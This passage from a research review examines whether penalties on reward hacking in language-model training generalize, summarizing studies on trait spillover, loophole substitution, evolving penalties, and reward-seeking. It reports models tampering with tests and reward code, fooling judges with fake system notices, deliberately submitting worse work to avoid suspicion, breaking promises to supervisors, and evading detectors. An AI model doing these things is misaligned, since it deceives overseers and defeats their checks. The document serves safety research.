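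However, the ratio ignores the direction of the change, so a trait that gets worse counts the same as one that gets better. Two corrections could both have a ratio of 0.27 even if one made a model more honest and the other made it more spiteful. Similarly, even if training a model to be less sycophantic changed its traits by the same distance as training it to be more sycophantic, the first might not undo the changes caused by the second.

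The runs toward less of a trait also used demonstrations of the low end of the trait rather than penalties on the high end. This matters because the effects of SFT and RL spread differently even when both target the same trait. The rank correlation between their effects on other traits was only 0.42 (1 would mean the same order of effects, and 0 no relation). The experiment therefore supports the claim that corrections can spread, but it provides little evidence about penalties in particular.

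#### Changes that have nothing to do with the correction

Some of the spread would have happened regardless of which trait the training targeted. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on neutral answers that weren't meant to teach any trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits about half as much as targeted training typically shifted the traits it didn't target. Averaged over all the traits trained with SFT, the same model showed less care for the user (−0.99) and complied more often with harmful requests (+0.56).

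The likely reason is that further training undoes some of the training that turned Qwen3.5-9B into an assistant. Across the 24 traits, the model's average shift closely matched the difference between the model and its base version, which has had only pretraining (rank correlation 0.88). A developer who fine-tunes a model to correct one behavior could therefore make others worse, even if the correction teaches the right lesson.

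Fine-tuning on some specific traits also had unwelcome effects in all three models. Fine-tuning for cooperation made them more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.84) and more punitive (+0.62). Fine-tuning on claims to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a seemingly harmless trait on a harmful one.

#### Forecasting the spread

If a shared character explained the spread, someone who understood that character should be able to predict the spread. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the definitions and test questions but none of the results. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of at most about 0.35 with the actual effects of SFT, and 0.32 when they told it to assume that traits go together as they do in people. The models' forecasts of their own changes were worse, at about 0.24.

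Outside forecasters didn't clearly do better. Before releasing the data, a member of the team held a public contest to predict the results (megasilverfist, 2026, *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*). The best outside entry scored 0.36, but it left 672 predictions blank. With the blanks counted as predictions of no change, it scored 0.28. The highest possible score was 0.85, so the results contained a good deal of pattern that no entrant predicted.

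Simple experiments predicted the effects of SFT better than theories did. For a given model, the effects of the same SFT on the other two models predicted the results with a correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to show a trait, without any training, predicted the effects of SFT with a correlation of 0.58. So a developer who wants to know how a correction will affect other behavior should probably try it on another model first.

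One possible shortcut for correcting an unwanted trait is to train a model to have it, see which good traits decline, and then strengthen those. This works only if the influence between two traits is similar in both directions. It mostly wasn't for SFT (0.18), but the relationship was much stronger for RL (0.56), so the shortcut might be worth trying there.

The spread has some structure. Hunter and colleagues found three clusters of traits that appeared in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation. The first contained honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics. The second had agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness and spite at the other. The third contained narcissism and power-seeking. Corrections presumably spread further within a cluster than between clusters. The team considers the persona selection account "directionally correct"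 but far from complete, partly because it doesn't explain why SFT and RL have such different side effects.

### Restoring a misaligned model

The most striking corrections have been to models that narrow training had just made misaligned. Wang and colleagues restored the alignment of such models by fine-tuning them on a few hundred benign examples, far fewer than the 6,000 in the original insecure-code dataset. Good behavior, like bad behavior, can evidently spread from a small dataset.

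Persona selection offers a simple explanation. Of the three invented programmers in the section on why narrow training spreads, the malicious one had 87% of the weight after three examples of insecure code. The conscientious, careless and malicious programmers write secure code 98%, 70% and 10% of the time, so then training the model on three examples of secure code would cut the malicious programmer's weight to about 2%.

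But most of that weight goes to the careless programmer, who now has 96%. The conscientious programmer doesn't have the most weight until about the fifteenth example. A correction could similarly remove the most alarming behavior quickly and leave a milder fault that wouldn't show up in answers to the usual questions about hitmen and dictators.

A recently misaligned model is also unusually easy to correct, because it was a helpful assistant shortly before, and OpenAI's work on helpful-assistant features suggests much of that character survives. A model that has pursued a proxy goal through months of RL may have no equally good earlier state to return to. The benign examples were also demonstrations rather than penalties.

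### Rewarding good behavior

In June 2026, OpenAI published the largest experiment so far on whether good behavior learned through RL generalizes. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues described fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and planning for what might go wrong. They used a language model to create difficult conversations that called for these traits in twelve domains, from medicine to creative writing. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visiting VIP. A good response recommends a workaround, or limits the update to a few charging robots and includes a plan for reversing it.

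Each conversation came with criteria for what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. Responses with those failures scored lower, so in that sense the training penalized some bad behavior. But unlike an ordinary penalty on a detected hack, it also specified what to do instead, across many situations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with this data and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. They ran 53 evaluations covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health, all built by other researchers or teams for other purposes.

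| | Beneficial data from all domains | Beneficial data from health only |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that improved | 44 of 53 | 17 of 19 |
| Significant improvements | 30 | 14 |
| Significant regressions | 3 | 1 |
| Average change | +9.1 points | +11.3 points |

The health-only result is the closest counterpart to emergent misalignment, because all the new data came from one domain and the 19 evaluations covered others. In OpenAI's summary, Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote that the finding surprised them at first and partly inspired the project. The model became less deceptive in its written reasoning and cheated less on programming tasks that have no honest solution, where its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher means less cheating). If training on careful medical conversations can reduce cheating at code, the optimist has some reason to expect that training against hard-coding would also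 discourage tampering with the test file.

A control experiment suggests that the reward, and not just the subject matter of the new conversations, caused the improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the multi-domain conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model didn't improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven.

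#### How much of the improvement is refusal?

The model trained on beneficial traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusal is sometimes the right response to these tests, but a model that had only become more cautious would not have learned much about honest work.

To check, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the answers where neither model refused. Scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. But seven of the 20 measure traits that the training rewarded, and these account for most of the gain. The average gain on the other 13 is about 0.06, which includes a large gain for cheating on impossible programming tasks (+0.218) and almost none for deception in written reasoning (−0.003) or scheming (+0.002). In another set of tests, the rate of scheming fell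 from 68.0% to 39.4% counting all answers, including refusals. Much of that improvement may well have come from refusals, since the scheming score barely changed when they were excluded.

Even the result for programming depends on the measure. When the researchers tested how easily a monitor could detect bad behavior, they also recorded how often each model misbehaved on impossible programming tasks. The rates were similar, at 49.7% for the baseline and 47.3% for the beneficial-trait model.

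The models might also behave better because they recognize a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real conversations, which should be harder to tell apart from ordinary use. The new model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. The improvement therefore extends beyond artificial tests, though it may be smaller in normal use than the overall average suggests.

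#### Resistance to harmful training

Beneficial-trait training also made the model more resistant to later attempts to make it worse. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told the models to play a bad medical adviser, the average score on health tests fell by 0.251 for the baseline and by 0.119 for the model with beneficial-trait training. Both models improved by similar amounts when told to play a good adviser.

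They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. A model that had not been through RL lost 0.36 on a test of general misalignment, while the beneficial-trait model lost only 0.08. On one of the health tests, the two losses were much closer (0.35 and 0.31). So the beneficial-trait model still learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread less. We can't tell from this comparison whether the beneficial traits were responsible or whether any long course of RL would have had the same effect, because the other model had no RL.

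#### Is there a single trait behind all this?

Correcting one behavior might improve others if models had a general alignment trait that made them better or worse at everything at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such a trait in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is weak but higher than chance would produce (between −0.019 and 0.029). If one trait affected every evaluation equally, it would account for only about 11% of the variation in each.

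In a related analysis, the single pattern that best summarizes the differences between the models explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance. Some of what the evaluations share seems to be general ability, and adjusting for it reduced the average correlation to 0.063.

The result most relevant to penalties is that scores on two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and *School of Reward Hacks*, were not strongly correlated across the models. A developer can't assume that a model that has stopped cheating on one has stopped on the other.

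These correlations describe finished models that differ in many ways, so they are only indirect evidence about what one change in training does. Two behaviors could be almost unrelated across models and still improve together when a particular kind of training affects both, as happened with the health data. But the correlations count against a single general trait that any good correction would improve. Several narrower dispositions, like the clusters that Hunter and colleagues found, fit the evidence better.

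#### A replication with open models

The finding doesn't depend on OpenAI's unreleased training data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own data and reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. After 100 steps of GRPO, the model showed more of the beneficial traits in domains it hadn't trained on, did better on alignment benchmarks, and was harder to steer with harmful personas.

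Samyani and Jozdien found much weaker effects in the other models they tried, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suggest that the synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, or that newer models had less room for improvement. The weak results are less worrying if the models had little room to improve. But if data quality was the problem, a correction may need to be better than the model's existing behavior in ways that a simple penalty can't provide. Emergent misalignment also varied widely between models, so it would be surprising if good behavior spread equally well in all of them.

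### How much might a correction leave behind?

None of these experiments measured the removal of a behavior the way Mukherjee and colleagues measured the spread of unsafe advice, using one line to relate the in-domain rate to the out-of-domain rate. The table is only an illustration, and it assumes that the same kind of line holds when a correction removes a behavior, with an intercept *α* of 0. The first slope is within the range they found from medical advice to home repair, and the second is lower.

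| In-domain rate after correction | Out-of-domain rate if *β* = 0.6 | Out-of-domain rate if *β* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correction) | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 31% | 37% |
| 5% | 16% | 26% |
| 1% | 8% | 18% |

With a slope of 0.6, cutting a behavior from 50% to 5% in-domain would leave it at about 16% elsewhere. This comes from converting 5% to a probit of −1.645, multiplying by 0.6 to get −0.987, and converting back. The behavior would be about two-thirds rarer in domains that the training never touched, but still about three times as common there as in the developers' in-domain tests.

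In *Countdown-Code*, the largest penalty reduced hacking on the puzzles from at least 85% to under 20%, and cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. These figures give a rough slope of about 0.4 or less on the probit scale, and the LeetCode figures give a similar one. Two points can't show that the relationship is linear, and the rates for puzzles and programs don't measure quite the same thing. But if the slope for penalties is that low, even a penalty that reduced hard-coding from 50% to 1% would leave the model altering tests in roughly one case in six.

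## When do penalized models move to another loophole?

When developers close one loophole, a model tends to move to another that still earns reward, if it already tries that one occasionally. Khalifa and colleagues left their model no such loophole in training, but when other researchers left some open, their models usually found them.

Many of those researchers didn't use a penalty, though, which matters for the argument about personas. Developers who want a coding model to stop hard-coding answers could do any of the following:

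- block the exploit, for instance with hidden tests that a hard-coded program fails, so that it scores the same as an honest program that doesn't work;
- penalize it, by detecting hard-coded programs and taking something off their reward;
- filter it out, by deleting hard-coded programs from the examples that the model imitates in SFT.

The persona argument for penalties assumes that giving hard-coding a bad score makes the model less like the kind of character who would hard-code. Filtering gives hard-coding no score. When the loophole is blocked, an attempt to hard-code gets the same bad score as an honest mistake, so the score discourages incompetence as much as cheating.

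Blocks and penalties overlap in their effects, because RL uses only the resulting rewards. Under GRPO, a blocked exploit still scores below the group average whenever another attempt passes, so training discourages it somewhat. A penalty separates cheating from incompetence most clearly when it gives cheating a lower reward than honest failure.

### Blocking one exploit

Blocking some loopholes can fail because the designers overlooked another. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a training environment with many tests that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS could not overwrite or get around with special cases. The researchers expected the model to need real reasoning to evade them. Instead, it learned to replace bash, the program that runs commands, which was a trick it could memorize.

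In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which loophole a model would exploit first, including after they had removed one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems and used a second language model to judge whether its answers matched the correct ones. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A separate program checked whether the answers were actually correct, but its results did not affect the reward.

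Their account starts from the fact that RL can reinforce a trick only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates a trick's exposure. With 256 responses per training step, it comes to

*exposure = 256 × p × a*,

where *p* is the share of the model's responses that use the trick before RL, and *a* is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. The result is the number of times per step that the trick earns reward at the start of training. The table shows two runs with the same judge and two tricks each.

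| Run | Trick | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claiming that advanced algorithms confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Calling the answer correct and mentioning theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| B | Calling the answer correct and mentioning theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| B | Posing as a system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

In both runs, the model first exploited the trick with the higher exposure. In run A the judge accepted that trick less often than the other, and in run B the model produced it less often, so neither rate alone would have predicted this in both runs. The same pattern held in the main experiment, which had 14 tricks and 36 runs. A trick took off in 12 of the runs, and each time it was the one with the highest exposure. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those 12.

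Lyu and colleagues then repeated four runs with one trick ruled out from the start, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of the four, but only two of the runs tested whether it predicts substitution. The other two ruled out a trick that hadn't been winning, and the old winner won again. When the winner was ruled out, the trick with the next-highest exposure took over in one run, as predicted. In the other, exposure predicted the fake system notice, but a trick with lower exposure won.

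The miss probably happened because the judge accepted the fake notice on 30% of problems, compared with 26% of the model's responses overall, so using the trick was hardly better than answering normally. In both runs, though, removing the winning exploit only delayed the model's first exploit, by 10 steps out of 300 in one run and 20 in the other.

A model can also switch loopholes when nobody has blocked the first one. In several runs, after one trick had spread, a second trick that the judge accepted more often spread quickly too, and sometimes replaced the first entirely. Developers who patch a loophole and later see a new one might therefore blame the patch for a change that would have happened anyway.

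This evidence is more informative about how RL selects among loopholes than about whether a penalty weakens a model's inclination to use them. Before the experiment, the model almost never produced any of the 14 tricks (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its fine-tuning data. In control runs without the planted tricks, no exploit became common within 300 steps. If a model never tries a loophole during a training run, RL can't reinforce it in that run, however highly the grader would reward it.

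#### When honest work rarely pays

All of the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiments took off on hard problems. On easy ones, even tricks with high exposure went nowhere. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight responses to a problem, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of

*√(7(1 − q) / 8q)*.

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and almost two thirds of those to easy problems, so an accepted response had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and about 0.7 on easy ones. A successful trick therefore changes the model much more when few of the model's other attempts succeed.

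*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found a similar dependence in models that could rewrite the tests for their own code. At first, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct often replaced the tests with new ones that their programs also failed. This earned little reward, and after about 10 training steps they turned to honest solutions. Most of the problems were too hard for them, and at around step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that always passed. Both models went through these phases in all five repetitions.

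A developer who checked at step 20 might have concluded that the models had become honest because one hack had failed. Their retreat from hacking lasted only until they found a better hack, much like the quiet periods in Arbital's story about the AI and heroin.

To test whether the models had returned to hacking because honest reward was scarce, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang instead made the problems easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking. Nobody had penalized the original hack, so we can't tell from these results what a penalty would have done to the general tendency to hack. The results suggest that a correction is more likely to last when the model can earn reward honestly.

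### A hundred rounds of patches

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, repeatedly closed loopholes in simulated versions of real regulations. They restored 32 sets of rules, on matters such as insider trading and airline tickets, to their form before anyone fixed certain known loopholes. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was not told to look for loopholes, read the rules and a list of which outcomes earn points, then wrote a plan. Another language model worked out the plan's outcome and scored it.

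Whenever a loophole worked, the system added a rule against it to Qwen's instructions. Any plan that broke one of these rules earned zero reward. The model trained with RL found 61% of the loopholes that real institutions later closed. An untrained copy that saw its own growing list of rules found 43%, so RL improved the search beyond what seeing the rules did.

Some of the sequences resemble real legislation. In the rules for generic drugs, one early loophole let a company repeatedly delay a competitor's approval by 30 months, until the US Congress closed it in 2003. After the simulated patch, the model's next strategies used settlements that delay competition, which the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later strategies used reformulated drugs to extend a monopoly. Bills against some of these practices are still pending.

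Most environments ran for 10 rounds, but Liu and colleagues extended five to 100. The model kept finding loopholes throughout, 219 in total, ranging from 12 in the rules for basketball salaries to 65 in those for airline tickets. But the patches had an effect, as scores in most of the five environments peaked early and then declined. By the last round, no plan passed the checks in four of the five.

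But the later plans often kept the old exploit and changed only how it looked. In the drug patent and credit card environments, the model adapted its plans to the wording of the patches but kept the same underlying mechanism. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patches, many of which restricted the visible way of earning points but left the exploit itself available.

They also tried multiplying the points each environment already deducted for bad outcomes, such as 100 for a suspended account, by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. However, these deductions penalize getting caught, so a more careful exploit avoids them just as effectively as honest compliance.

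This looks very much like the nearest unblocked strategy, but the setup is a weak test of the persona argument. The model was asked to score well under the rules, and a plan that broke a rule got the same zero as a badly written one. A tax adviser who looks for a new loophole after every reform isn't necessarily a bad character, and may even be doing what the client asked. So the experiment doesn't show whether a model would keep looking for loopholes if the training treated exploiting them as misconduct.

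### Penalties that had to keep changing

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game its reward, starting with political flattery. The model sometimes went further than its training and rewrote the code that calculated its reward. When they retrained it not to game the milder tasks, this tampering became rarer but didn't disappear.

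Two years later, Khalifa and colleagues' penalty also partly reduced cheating at programming exercises. In both cases, the model earned no reward from the neighboring loophole during the correction. This made the test easier than many real cases, where developers who overlook a loophole will often be rewarding it in the same training run.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied the less favorable case. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories and, separately, to reply to patients as a counselor. Responses were scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while response quality began to fall on outside benchmarks.

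The habits that earned high scores spread widely. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end of training almost all stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the model's written reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. For stories, the share of reasoning that mentioned the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

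Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, adds penalties as such habits appear. Every five training steps, another language model reads a sample of responses and may add one new bad habit to a list of those the reward model seems to favor. A judge then checks every response for every habit on the list, and each match lowers the response's score by half a point.

The penalties worked fairly well. Counseling replies ended up with fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties. Late in training, the score on the counseling benchmark, which runs from 1 to 6, was 3.84 instead of 3.39. But this took 20 different penalties over 200 steps, and the stories took another 15. If the early penalties had generalized widely, we'd expect less need for later ones.

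By step 37, the list already included four penalties for other kinds of padding, but replies opening with "Okay" kept spreading just as they did without penalties. The spread stopped only when a penalty covered that kind of opening specifically. Similarly, the model kept adding unrequested explanations, and new penalties for roughly the same fault entered the list five times.

| Training step | What the new penalty targeted |
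|---|---|
| 25 | Several sentences of science before a simple activity |
| 57 | The clinical reasoning behind a suggested exercise |
| 102 | A short lecture on why a symptom matters |
| 162 | A long account of why a technique works |
| 177 | A story about how a tool works, ahead of the suggestion to use it |

The model may have moved just outside each description in turn, as in Arbital's story. Baldo and colleagues used a second check to reject any new penalty that an active one already covered, which supports this reading. But the descriptions overlap so much that the check may have missed duplicates. If it did, the model had kept its old habit rather than moving to a new one.

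These penalties also targeted style. Saying "Okay" too often isn't dishonest, and it doesn't suggest a counselor who would also lecture patients. The persona argument therefore predicts that a penalty on one habit will have little effect on the other. It predicts more spread between hard-coding and test tampering, because a cheat would do both. Dynalize is good evidence that a penalty can stay narrow while a reward model keeps rewarding other habits, but it is weaker evidence about penalties on misconduct.

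#### Repairing the grader

Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model itself. They collected about 15,000 pairs of counseling replies in which the better reply had none of the listed habits and the worse reply had at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, retrained the reward model, and used it to train a new counselor.

Benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the habits Dynalize found with the new reward model were different from the earlier ones, though stacked questions and long explanations appeared again. One new habit was ending a conversation with a single curt word or phrase, such as "Night.", which is almost the opposite of padding.

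Retraining had barely changed how accurately the reward model predicted people's preferences, from 78.5% to 78.6%. It still misjudged more than a fifth of the test pairs, so there were plenty of errors left to exploit. The new counselor had never been penalized for the old habits, so this result concerns the reward model's remaining flaws, not how a penalty affects a model's character.

### Filtering out the behavior

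Developers can also try to keep a behavior out of a model by removing it from the fine-tuning examples. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to the combination of pretraining and SFT, so the SFT data is a natural place to intervene. But Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reported in June 2026 that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly.

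The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from a more capable Gemini model. It picked up two traits, a tendency to doubt that the year is really 2026 and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. When the answers to the same prompts came from other companies' models, it didn't pick them up.

They then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two available answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the other models' answers removed the doubts about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results for blackmail followed the same pattern, with 540 role-play prompts.

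Persona selection is one possible explanation. Suppose the remaining 9,266 answers all sound like a character who also doubts the date. Deleting the other answers removes some of the evidence for that character but adds none for a different one. Replacing them does add such evidence, because the assistant takes the date for granted in the new answers. Google DeepMind also considers a simpler explanation, that the filter missed mild versions of the behavior in the remaining examples. It doesn't choose between the two. The traits spread differently enough that a single "Gemini" character is unlikely to account for all of them.

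Filtering was the most effective correction in *Countdown-Code*, where the hacks were easy to identify and the other examples gave no sign of a tendency to hack. The closest equivalent in RL is screening, which leaves flagged responses out of training. Wong, Engels and Nanda compared screening with penalties in *Steering RL Training*. Penalties reduced reward hacking more, whatever the accuracy of the monitor that flagged the responses, but they also did more damage to the model's coding ability when the monitor was inaccurate.

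A failed filter is therefore weak evidence that a penalty would fail too. If anything, the replacement experiment supports optimism about penalties, because changing the answers to about 7% of the prompts removed a trait that the model would otherwise have learned from the other 93%.

### Rewarded neighbors and superficial penalties

In most of these cases, the grader still rewarded behavior close to what it had stopped rewarding. Lyu and colleagues' judges still accepted other tricks, Liu and colleagues' simulator still gave points for other exploits, and Baldo and colleagues' reward model still favored other habits. The toy model of two loopholes behaves the same way when altered tests keep earning full reward. These cases don't show that a penalty leaves the general tendency untouched, because the penalty might weaken that tendency while the other rewards more than offset the change. Separating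 the two effects requires measuring the use of a loophole that earned no reward during the correction, as Denison's and Khalifa's groups did.

A penalty can also be too small to change which behavior earns the most reward. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems under a prompt that permitted shortcuts. In one setup, some problems had faulty tests that only a shortcut could pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and a penalty of 0.5, a detected shortcut still earned more than an honest failure, and 81% of the passing solutions were cheats, about as many as without any penalty. With a penalty of 10, the share fell below 5%.

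Penalties also tend to fail when they target how the behavior looks. Jiang and colleagues tried a large penalty based on a detector that used only the words in a program. The model learned to write its shortcuts largely without comments, the detector stopped recognizing them, and cheating returned to 46% of the passing solutions in training. Equally large penalties held when they were based on the program's structure or the model's internal activity. The model could escape the word-based penalty by keeping the old loophole and describing it differently, so it didn't need a new one. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in plans that satisfied the wording of a patch but kept the exploit.

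Whether a penalty based on the model's internal activity keeps preventing hacking can depend on how the penalty enters training. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares two ways of using a monitor that reads this activity. Subtracting the monitor's score from the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs. Adding the score to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimizes, worked at first but usually failed with longer training. By step 720, no monitor used this second way could still flag examples of hacking at its original threshold, even in runs where the model rarely hacked.

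A plausible explanation is that training can lower a penalty in the loss by changing the model's internal activity without changing its behavior. A penalty in the reward depends on the model's responses, so the most direct way to avoid it is to produce different ones. But training can still favor responses that the monitor scores incorrectly, and Wong, Engels and Nanda saw some models learn to exploit their monitors' flaws.

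## Can a penalty teach the wrong general lesson?

If a penalty on hard-coding generalizes and the coding model also stops altering tests, the model may have come to prefer honest work. Or it may have learned a different general lesson, to avoid whatever its graders catch, in which case it would leave the tests alone only while it expects someone to check them. Its behavior in training would look the same either way.

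The second model is a training gamer, which behaves well in training because it expects a reward for doing so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. After gaining unauthorized access to a task's answers, a model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A penalty on suspiciously good results could easily encourage this behavior.

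### Three characters and one penalty

An example with invented numbers shows why a penalty separates these two characters so poorly. It uses the persona selection formula, which multiplies each character's weight by its chance of producing the training data. In the example, graders penalize hack A but miss hack B.

| | Honest worker | Training gamer | Indiscriminate cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before training | 50% | 10% | 40% |
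| Chance of avoiding hack A | 99% | 95% | 30% |
| Weight after avoiding A once | 70% | 13% | 17% |
| Chance of using hack B | 2% | 90% | 70% |
| Weight after one reward for B | 6% | 48% | 47% |

For the third row, the products are 0.495, 0.095 and 0.12, and dividing each by their sum of 0.71 gives the new weights. (The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The cheater loses more than half its weight, as the optimist would hope. But the gamer gains weight too, because it avoids hack A almost as reliably as the honest worker does. The odds of honest worker to gamer improve only from 5:1 to about 5.2:1. More of the same evidence doesn't help much. After ten examples of avoiding A, the cheater has almost no weight left, but the gamer has 12%, slightly more than it started with.

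A single reward for hack B multiplies the gamer's odds against the honest worker by 45, and it would take about 92 examples of avoiding A to offset that. If the reward for B comes after the ten examples, the gamer ends up with 86% of the weight, compared with 48% without them, because the penalty has already removed the cheater, the main other explanation for that reward. Thoroughly penalizing one hack can therefore make rewards for an undetected hack select more strongly for gaming.

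Real training doesn't shift a model's character this fast, and training examples aren't independent pieces of evidence, so the ratios are more instructive than the speed. No amount of evidence that two characters would both produce can be used to distinguish between them.

Højmark and colleagues make the same point about training in general. Developers usually deal with a proxy goal by adding training situations where it and the intended goal lead to different behavior. This may not work on a model that pursues the grader's approval, because it can predict what the grader wants in each new situation and do that. If such a model misbehaves and is penalized, it may update only its beliefs about what graders check in that setting. A model that learns graders look for hard-coding learns little about whether they also look for altered tests. The model would then move to the nearest unblocked strategy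 after all.

### Does RL produce training gamers?

Visible misbehavior has been declining in frontier models, and Apollo Research asks whether the models are becoming aligned or just better at producing what graders reward. Its July 2026 study with OpenAI, by Højmark and colleagues, measures "reward-seeking", which they define as how far a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The term covers models that pursue reward for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect some other goal.

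Asking a model directly doesn't work well. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognized that they were being tested. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They therefore changed models' beliefs through fine-tuning. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and papers. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, called a comprehension, and users prefer loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. The documents describe only what each party likes, never how a model behaves. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks, and the measure of reward-seeking is

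*gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)*.

*R₁* is how often the first copy uses comprehensions, *R₂* is how often the second does, and *logit(R)* is the natural logarithm of *R / (1 − R)*. A positive gap means the model follows the grader.

The opposing party is necessary because models tend to assume that authorities agree. In an early version without one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was told that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and used them. With opposing parties, the method mostly identified whom a model had been trained to please, but a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four evaluations.

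#### More RL, more attention to the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from an RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The model's preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

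They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. According to one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
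|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards task completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by roughly 70. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as serious failures. It then reasoned that its grader probably runs unit tests, made the promise, and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

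The 9% figure is more worrying for anyone who relies on penalties, because a developer who saw only that condition would conclude that the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one.

Rewarding hacks also increased reward-seeking. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the use of comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. The synthetic documents never mentioned test files, so rewarding one particular hack seems to have strengthened a general tendency to please the grader. This resembles the last row of the table of three characters, where one reward for hack B favors the gamer.

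None of these experiments tested a penalty. The o3 results come from a single RL run, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released did have safety training. The fine-tuning could also have changed more than the models' beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier result that is closer to the question of corrections. In the same two organizations' work on training models not to scheme, the training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues call this preliminary support for their worry, which seems about right.

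### The reason for a behavior can decide what generalizes

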